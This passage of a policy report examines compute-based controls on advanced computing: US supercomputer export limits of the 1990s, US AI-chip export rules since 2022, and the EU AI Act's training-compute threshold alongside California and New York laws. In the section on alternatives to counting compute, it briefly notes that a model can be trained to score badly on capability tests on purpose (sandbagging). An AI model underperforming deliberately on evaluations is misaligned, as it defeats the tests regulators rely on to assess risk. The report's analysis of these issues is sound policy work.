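| Date announced or adopted | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
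|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries of concern |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers in the same countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in the same countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in the same countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in the same countries |
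| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in the same countries |

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

### The auditors' criticisms

GAO's 2000 report called the controls "ineffective" because they applied to individual machines and ignored clusters. It also found that the government was basing limits on what manufacturers were about to sell. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the 26,000 expected from the next generation of eight-processor computers. Setting limits this way accounts for the lower bound but not the upper one.

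By law, the president had to tell Congress about every military use that a higher limit would make possible, and how each would affect national security. In a 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer had listed 172 uses at up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report covered 22. No one in government seemed to know which countries could make good use of the computers, either. Goodman and his colleagues had asked the national security agencies and received few answers.

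The Commerce and Defense Departments generally accepted what GAO said about clusters and MTOPS. They rejected its proposal for a panel of experts, saying that the government was already reviewing the problem. When GAO asked for evidence of this review, they provided none. Commerce added that the best countermeasure was to make sure the American military kept its access to advanced computers. The Energy Department supported the panel.

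The government justified the next increase, to a limit of 190,000, by predicting that ten companies would be selling computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a computer. Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but said they made no difference, since countries could get the same performance from clusters. But the Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer.

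GAO's position had also shifted. In 2000 it said clusters had made the limit ineffective. In 2002 it complained that a higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. Both could be true, because clusters could handle some military problems and not others. The right limit depended on which problems clusters could handle, and the government had still not analyzed that.

### A new formula in 2006

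Experts had been unhappy with MTOPS for years. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, academics and industry representatives found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They recommended reconsidering any such measure every two years. GAO later described several alternatives. One was to count processors, but nobody could agree on what counted as a processor. Another was to restrict the equipment that links computers, but it was too late for that because manufacturers around the world already made it. GAO also described requiring licences only for computers fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful, so that the limit would rise automatically.

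The United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law the following April. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and weights them by the type of processor:

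Adjusted Peak Performance = 0.9 × vector processors' peak speed + 0.3 × other processors' peak speed

The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS, or trillion FLOP per second. A vector computer with a peak of 1 trillion FLOP per second scores 0.9, while a computer with the same peak built from ordinary microprocessors scores 0.3. The formula therefore concentrates control on specialised machines, which are easier to track and better at problems that are hard to split into parts. It also ties the measure more closely to one kind of chip architecture, and it does not stop buyers from linking uncontrolled computers.

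### What carries over to AI chips

US export limits on AI chips since 2022 also use calculated performance, so a new chip architecture could make them outdated in the same way. The 1995 test also applies to AI, where the lower bound is the compute a rival can assemble from chips it already has, makes itself or can buy despite the rules. The upper bound is the compute needed for whatever capability the control is meant to deny.

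In the 1990s, the gap between the two bounds was closing mainly from below. Goodman and colleagues expected uncontrollable performance to rise by about 35% a year between 1995 and 1997. They noted that better algorithms also reduced the computing a given task needed, but treated this as a slow change. In AI, even the slowest trend Barnett cites cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, so the gap could close from above even if no chips were smuggled. New and more demanding uses may keep an export limit worthwhile, but they don't keep a halt aimed at one capability effective.

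Network speed matters for AI controls too. Training a large AI model resembles the weather problem more than the image-analysis one, so it still favours large clusters in one place. But clusters of ordinary computers were a minor concern in 1995, and by 2000 their performance was more than twice the export limit, so it would be unwise to assume that slow networks between sites will protect an AI control for long.

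The biggest difference is in manufacturing. American companies or their licensees designed nearly all the important microprocessors in 1995, but this gave the government little control, because the same chips went into workstations and personal computers that dealers sold worldwide. A government that can restrict what TSMC and ASML sell has a form of control that officials in the 1990s lacked. It can also restrict AI chips with less harm to ordinary computer sales, since most large AI systems use specialised processors.

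That advantage applies more to making new chips than to tracking those already sold. AI chips are small and easy to move, and manufacturers sell far more of them than the several thousand units that the most optimistic companies in 1995 thought they could track. Goodman and colleagues' criteria would therefore favour watching large data centres over trying to locate every chip.

The ideas that GAO collected in 2000 included attaching a monitor to each exported computer. Officials and industry representatives objected that this required the buyer's cooperation, that a buyer left alone with the monitor could tamper with it unnoticed, and that it would not show what the computer was being used for. Anyone proposing on-chip mechanisms for AI has to answer the same objections.

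## US export limits on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China any AI chip above certain performance limits. It has since repeatedly changed what it measures. Nvidia designed chips to fit the first two sets of limits. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad that they could not import.

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule aimed to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, intelligence work and surveillance. The Bureau said it would refuse most licence applications by default.

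The table lists each measure, its limit and the chips that matter most. TOPS means trillions of operations per second, and GB/s means gigabytes per second.

| Date | Measure | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bits per operation × TOPS, and speed of links to other chips | Licence needed at 4,800 or more *and* 600 GB/s or more | A100: 4,992 and 600 GB/s; A800: 4,992 and 400 GB/s; H800: about 15,800 and 400 GB/s |
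| October 2023 | Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per operation; performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in mm² | Main tier: TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more. Lower tier: TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | H20: TPP 2,368, density about 2.9 |
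| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination | The H20's own level | H20: 4,000 GB/s memory, 900 GB/s links |
| January 2026 | TPP and total memory bandwidth | Case-by-case review below 21,000 *and* 6,500 GB/s | H200: 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s; AMD's MI325X: 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s |
| November 2026 | Combined TPP that a data centre provides to Chinese companies | Licence needed above 12,000,000 | About 758 H200s |

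### October 2022: two limits, and one of them easy to avoid

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both limits. Nvidia's A100 reached both. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links to other chips run at exactly 600 GB/s. Multiplying by the number of bits puts different precisions on one scale, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score either way.

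The Bureau included link speed because it matters for training across many chips. But the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it did the same to its newer and much faster H100 and called the result the H800.

Both chips kept their full speed on the arithmetic used for AI. Slower links between chips delay training, but engineers can avoid much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data moves between them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s.

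### October 2023: counting silicon

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test. Its reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI" with military applications. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept essentially the same score as the 2022 rule but renamed it total processing performance. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under control, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800.

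The new measure, performance density, was aimed at buyers who link many small chips instead of buying one large one. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would score about 3,960, below 4,800. But each would also have only a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be about 19, far above the limit of 5.92. To lower the density, a designer has to use more silicon for the same performance, which makes the chip expensive to produce.

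Nvidia accepted that expense with the H20, which was reported within a month of the new rule. The chip is about as large as an H100 but has only 15% of the processing speed. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier would have covered it, and its density of 2.9 is under the other cut-off of 3.2.

### Why the H20 mattered

The 2023 limits ignored how fast a chip can read its own memory, and this often determines how fast it can generate text.

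A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory, and it then performs only about two operations with each. Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. For a single user, the highest possible speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model:

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

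H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

The H20 beats the H100 here, despite its much slower processor. At 57 tokens per second, the H20 would use less than 3% of its processing speed.

A company serving many users can use a chip more efficiently by reading the parameters once to compute everyone's next token. In this simple model, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at around 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. A company with many users and short conversations would therefore still prefer the H100. But the chip also has to store and reread a separate record of each conversation, which users can't share, so memory matters more as conversations get longer.

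The H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for inference, and the Bureau's metrics covered only training. Chinese companies wanted large numbers of H20s. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales during the part of one quarter before the government intervened.

### From stopping the H20 to selling the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, officials cited the H20's possible use in supercomputers and also restricted AMD's MI308. Nvidia eventually took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

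This requirement closed the gap in the 2023 limits, but only briefly. In August 2025 the government granted licences to sell some H20s to certain Chinese customers. The sales brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026).

President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Officials had used processing performance as a measure in 2023 and memory bandwidth in April 2025. The H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20 and 20% more memory bandwidth.

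The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. Officials would review applications case by case for chips below both of the new limits, instead of presuming refusal. The rule names the H200 and MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores 20,800, just under the limit of 21,000. The government set the limits to fit existing chips, much as it had done with the supercomputer limit in August 2000. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits already in place.

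The rule is nevertheless better drafted than the earlier ones in some ways. It counts the bandwidth of all a chip's memory, so a designer can't lower the figure by moving memory outside the chip's package. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. An exporter also has to show that its sales of a chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. The 2022 and 2023 limits restricted each chip's performance but not how many chips a buyer could get.

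Nvidia's annual report says the company received a licence in February 2026 for small amounts of H200s but had not yet earned anything from them.

### Huawei's linked chips

Performance limits on American chips cannot stop a Chinese company from designing its own. Huawei's Ascend 910C is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips. To compensate, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C processors with optical cables so that they work as one machine.

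*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Each Huawei chip performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a third as many as each Nvidia chip. But the full Huawei system reaches about 300,000 trillion operations per second, against 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's. It also has 3.6 times the memory and about twice the memory bandwidth.

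SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei system uses 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's, or 2.3 times as much for each operation. This disadvantage matters less in China than it would in many countries, because China has been adding power stations quickly. In September 2025 Huawei announced a system of 8,192 newer chips for late 2026.

Builders of the 1990s clusters could buy their processors from any dealer, but Huawei depends on advanced factories and memory that are in short supply. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had relied on TSMC processor dies obtained through another company and on memory from South Korea. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024.

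Huawei is therefore constrained mainly by how many chips it can make. It has shown that it can compete with Nvidia's best system, but not that it can make enough systems to match American companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some analysts put the number several times higher. On Kessler's figure, a year's output would fill about 520 CloudMatrix systems and equal roughly 158,000 H200s in processing speed. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, which have about the same processing speed as H200s.

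### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could avoid the limits without any new technology, by renting chips over a network. The Bureau had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From November 2023 exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. So a Chinese company needed American permission to put the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

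A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely closes this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and also when the owner of chips already abroad changes their use. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

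Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just short of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. They would need four years to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which dates from 2024. A company at the limit could therefore do useful research and serve many users, but could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

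A developer might try to rent from several data centres, each below the limit. The rule counts facilities that share work over a network as one, but an operator might dispute whether its sites qualify. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. How much renting from several sites weakens the rule depends on how well a developer can train one model across sites that appear unconnected.

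The limit also counts only processing performance, as in 2023, so a data centre could choose chips with high memory bandwidth and provide more inference than its TPP suggests. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so how well the exemption works depends on how much the operator knows about what its customers are doing.

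The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely routes for diverting them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

### Whether the limits work

Critics argue that the limits encourage China to replace American chips and to need fewer of them. Huawei's systems support the first claim, since each Chinese buyer Nvidia has to turn away is a potential Huawei customer. Kessler has made a version of this argument, saying in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

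There is also evidence for the second claim. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Chinese developers have also saved compute through distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that distillation's growing use could undercut the chip limits.

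Defenders of the limits reply that total compute still determines which developers lead, because those with more chips can usually adopt the same efficient methods. They can point to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The new rule could also delay a larger Z.AI model, with about 3 trillion parameters, from its planned release in November 2026 to early 2027 or later.

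A doubled interval would be a smaller gain for the United States than it sounds. Suppose each new Moonshot model trails the best American one by the same amount as before when it comes out, and then falls further behind until the next release:

average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

Lengthening the gap between Moonshot's model releases from six months to twelve adds three months to their average lag behind American models. The effect would be larger if Moonshot's models also became worse relative to American ones at release.

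This evidence has clear weaknesses. The Moonshot figure, relayed by unnamed people, is an expectation about a complete loss of access that has not happened. Part of Z.AI's delay came from American companies' defences against distillation, not from chip limits. No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

The limits probably slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a strong reason to stop depending on American chips. Losing access to rented chips hurts a developer within months, while new factories take years to build. The defenders' case is therefore stronger over the next few years, and the critics' over a decade or more. A government that wants a temporary lead has reason to keep the limits, as long as it doesn't assume they will keep working.

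### Technical changes, political changes

The US issued the October 2023 rule in response to Nvidia slowing the links on its chips. The rule came 11 months after Nvidia announced the A800. The reason for the April 2025 licence requirement was also technical, that memory bandwidth is useful, but the requirement came 17 months after the first reports of the H20. By then Nvidia had been selling the chip in large numbers.

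The reversals were political. Nothing about the H20 had changed in the four months between the licence demand and the first licences. The H200 became eligible because the president had announced a deal, and the Bureau published the rule 38 days later. No technical change explains why the H200, which is better than the H20 in both respects, would have become safer to sell, although Kessler said that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology". The Trump administration also had political reasons for abandoning President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It announced that May, after protests from industry and allied countries, that it would not enforce the rule.

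The remote-access rule responded to both a loophole and political pressure. Renting remote access to chips was an obvious way around the limits from the day they began in October 2022, yet the government took more than four years to act. When it did, Congress was preparing to examine its record, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not write the rule, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

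The government took longer to decide to act than to write the rules. The Bureau prepared the January 2026 rule, which had careful definitions and a testing scheme, in just over five weeks. The government can move faster still by writing directly to manufacturers, as it did in April 2025 and in August 2022, when it sent notices to Nvidia and AMD weeks before the first rule. News of a replacement chip from Nvidia came out about a month after each of the first two rules.

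## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The European Union set its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in law, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change it fairly quickly, without a new act of parliament. France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold, and a study for the Commission's science service recommended one ten times as high. The Commission still had not changed it when enforcement began in August 2026.

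### What Article 51 says

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They have to test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. This threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's online copy of Article 51, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

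A presumption based on compute can apply to a harmless model. Article 52 of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that providers are expected under the Act to know this before training ends, since they allocate the compute in advance. A provider may therefore have to describe its model's capabilities before the model has finished training.

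The presumption can also miss a dangerous model, so the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists the criteria, which include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

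The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, a regulation it writes that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what could make a change necessary. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission said it might adjust the figure or add further thresholds. In the language of adaptive pathways, the law has two signposts but no review date and no trigger, because it doesn't specify how much algorithms have to improve before a change becomes necessary.

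### Which computation counts

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which is hard to define when developers build a model in many steps and with help from other models. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) tried to define it in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. They would let developers ignore small items that together make up less than 20% of the total.

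AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second condition matters. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and about 10^11 FLOP learning from it. A rule that counted only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the computation. The study includes the search because the resulting positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them.

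Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate text that one model writes for training another, because developers can store and reuse that text. But the Act's preamble lists the generation of such "synthetic data" among the activities that should count. The study's rule also looks easy to exploit. A developer whose model learns from its own attempts at problems would have to count the compute used for those attempts, while a developer that had an older model produce the solutions first would not, even if both used the same amount.

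Combined models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Their compute totals 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold. The study recommends counting only the largest component, because joining models adds less capability than the total suggests. The combined model would then fall just below the threshold. The study acknowledges that developers could hide compute this way, and suggests that regulators reconsider the rule if anyone does.

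### Two estimates of the same training run

Erben and colleagues propose requiring every provider to estimate its compute twice, once with the "six times" rule and once from the hardware it used. Across 23 published estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The final figure would be the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product.

For a model near the threshold, the choice of method can decide whether the duties apply. If the "six times" rule gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.4 times as much, the geometric mean is:

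√(9.0 × 10^24 × 1.26 × 10^25) ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

This model would exceed the threshold under the study's proposal. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers use either method, so the provider could choose the "six times" rule and stay below the threshold.

If regulators want only one method, the study recommends the hardware estimate, which doesn't depend on the model architecture and reveals less about a company's designs. But this method cannot separate the parts of a training run that count toward the threshold from those that don't.

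A second estimate also helps regulators check whether a provider has reported its compute honestly. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of a false report, and would investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The performance check would become less reliable after a change of architecture, because an honest developer with a much more efficient design would look the same as a dishonest one with an ordinary design. To tell them apart, the regulator would need access to the model or the data centre, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

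### Does one-bit arithmetic use fewer FLOP?

BitNet, a transformer variant published in 2023, stores most of its parameters as +1 or −1. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a number's sign, so a chip can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the six in the "six times" rule to as little as 0.16.

Their calculation starts from the energy that a model with 30 billion parameters uses. Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic takes 5.21 units for multiplications and 2.45 for additions, or 7.66 in total. BitNet takes 0.06 and 0.14, or 0.20 in total:

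7.66 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 38

6 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.16

For a model with the size and training data of Meta's largest Llama 3, the original rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. With a coefficient of 0.16, the result is about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

But this saving is in energy, while the threshold is measured in operations, where the saving is much smaller. Adding two small whole numbers takes far less energy than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, yet each counts as one operation. In the forward pass, a single addition replaces the multiplication and addition for each parameter. The same happens in the half of the backward pass that works out the effects of the inputs, which also multiplies by the one-bit parameters. The other half, which works out how to adjust the parameters, still needs both operations because neither number being multiplied is limited to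 +1 or −1. The coefficient is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the Llama-sized model comes to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. In practice, developers have generally trained such models on ordinary chips that imitate one-bit parameters with 16-bit arithmetic, which saves no operations.

A provider could also argue that Article 51's reference to "floating point operations", read literally, excludes the additions in BitNet's forward pass because they use whole numbers. Excluding them would reduce the coefficient to three, but the model would still be above the threshold.

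The study itself offers good reasons not to use 0.16. It advises regulators to count the operations a chip actually performs. It gives no discount for training with 16-bit rather than 32-bit numbers, even though this saves time and energy, because the resulting models are almost equally capable for the same number of operations. The same reasoning applies to one-bit parameters. The threshold is a stand-in for capability, so a discount makes sense only if one-bit models are less capable than ordinary models of the same size, and tests would have to show by how much.

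Energy use matters more for other controls than for the threshold. If chips designed for one-bit arithmetic greatly reduced the power needed for training, inspectors who look for large electricity loads would find it harder to spot a hidden data centre, regardless of how the law counted FLOP.

### Which way to move the threshold

A threshold meant to follow the most advanced models has to rise as developers train with more compute, while one meant to catch every model with a certain level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve.

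Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold would also catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They forecast that between 25 and 2,007 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by August 2026, a range too wide for planning an inspectorate.

They would then review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. A permanent body of experts would follow developments between reviews. Another option in the study is to tie the threshold to a tenth of the largest known training run. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate the threshold would rise tenfold about every year and a half. It would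 rise without a political decision, but developers could influence it by choosing which training runs to disclose, and it would not account for better algorithms.

A threshold that follows the frontier fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It suits a regulator who wants to learn what is coming, but it is less suited to preventing harm, because a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model appears. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate smaller models that pose systemic risks, so it does not need to lower the threshold to cover them. They give the same answer to Sara Hooker's objection that small models often outperform larger ones. Their case for a higher threshold therefore depends heavily on the Commission being willing and able to designate models.

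### What the Commission has done

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September about its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In October the European Commission (2025) announced the Joint Research Centre's study and five others on how to classify models.

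An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Delaying the criteria is unfortunate if the Commission intends to raise the threshold, because it would then have to rely more on designating models individually. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, with tens of models expected to pass the threshold within months.

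Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to models, order providers to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission explainer, says officials will still prefer technical discussions with providers and will use these powers where discussions are not enough. Neither the explainer nor the announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a new threshold or any model designated for its capabilities. The 60-member scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models had only recently held its first meeting.

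The number of models above the threshold is uncertain. In April 2026, the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions reported a count of 12 "notable" models, which it credited to Epoch AI. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, again crediting Epoch AI but taking the figure from another outlet. The two counts may cover different sets of models. The higher count is weakly sourced, but it fits better with the study's forecast of at least 25 by August. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would give an official number.

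The number of models above the threshold matters because the Commission has few people to evaluate them. The unit responsible had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person per model if there are 30 models, but if there were several hundred, most would get no serious examination and the threshold would no longer work as a filter.

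The American government changed its chip limits several times in four years, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with technology. The Commission, by contrast, has not changed its threshold, although it has a legal duty to keep it current, expert advice on how to do so and support from two large member states. A fixed trigger might help, such as a legal requirement to review the threshold whenever more models exceed it than the evaluation unit can handle.

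### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set compute thresholds, both ten times as high as the European one, and combine them with financial criteria. The table shows the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it in June 2025.

| Law | Compute | Other tests | How the threshold changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Commission can designate other models | Delegated act "when necessary" |
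| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 whole-number or floating-point operations | Heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | State technology department makes yearly recommendations from 2027; legislature decides |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million, or above $5 million for a model distilled from a covered one | Legislature decides |

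California's wording covers one-bit arithmetic better than the EU's because it includes integer operations. It also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other major changes to a model. California sets a fixed date for reviewing its threshold, which Article 51 does not, but the department can only recommend a new threshold, and lawmakers would have to pass it.

New York's original version had an unusual provision for distilled models, which are cheap to train. The $5 million test would have covered some of them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including its $500 million revenue test.

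### Alternatives to counting compute

A regulator could test capabilities directly. Such tests don't rely on the doubtful link between compute and capability, so they would still work after a change in model architecture or numerical format. Article 51 already allows this, since the Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. But tests come after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. Scores can change with the wording of a question, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging). A poor score may also mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to draw out an ability. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score, which is harder to manipulate but still comes after training. Someone also has to choose which of the many thousands of existing models to test, and training compute is an easy way to do that.

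The *number of users* is a better guide to some harms than to others. A model that gives bad medical advice or manipulates people does more damage the more people use it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Companies usually know how many customers they have, and the AI Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users have access to it. But a single user can misuse a model for a cyberattack. A user count also comes too late to prevent harm at release, misses models that a developer uses only internally, and is unreliable for models that anyone can download and copy.

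Erben and colleagues also examine a threshold based on training cost. They put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, using 2024 estimates, so New York's $100 million threshold would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the state's compute threshold. Computation becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so the same money would buy about 4.5 times as much after five years. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues see little advantage over counting FLOP, which seems right for a single model.

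The case for counting money is stronger when the duties apply to the whole developer. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and computing, and apply to all its advanced models, including those it has not released. Regulators would no longer need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, or how to divide compute among models that helped to train each other. A shift in spending from training to inference, which a training threshold leaves out, would also matter less. Spending is a better measure than revenue, which California uses, because a new company can spend billions on AI before it earns much.

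If a new architecture let a small developer train a dangerous model for a few million dollars, both a spending threshold and a compute threshold would miss it. Capability tests could catch it, but only if someone thought to run them. A sensible rule would therefore use spending or compute to decide who has to report, use tests to decide what duties follow, and let the regulator designate dangerous models from developers below the threshold. The AI Act already contains most of this, but to make it work, the Commission would have to publish the capability tests it intends to use and show that it is willing to designate models.

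## DeepSeek and the falling compute cost of a given capability

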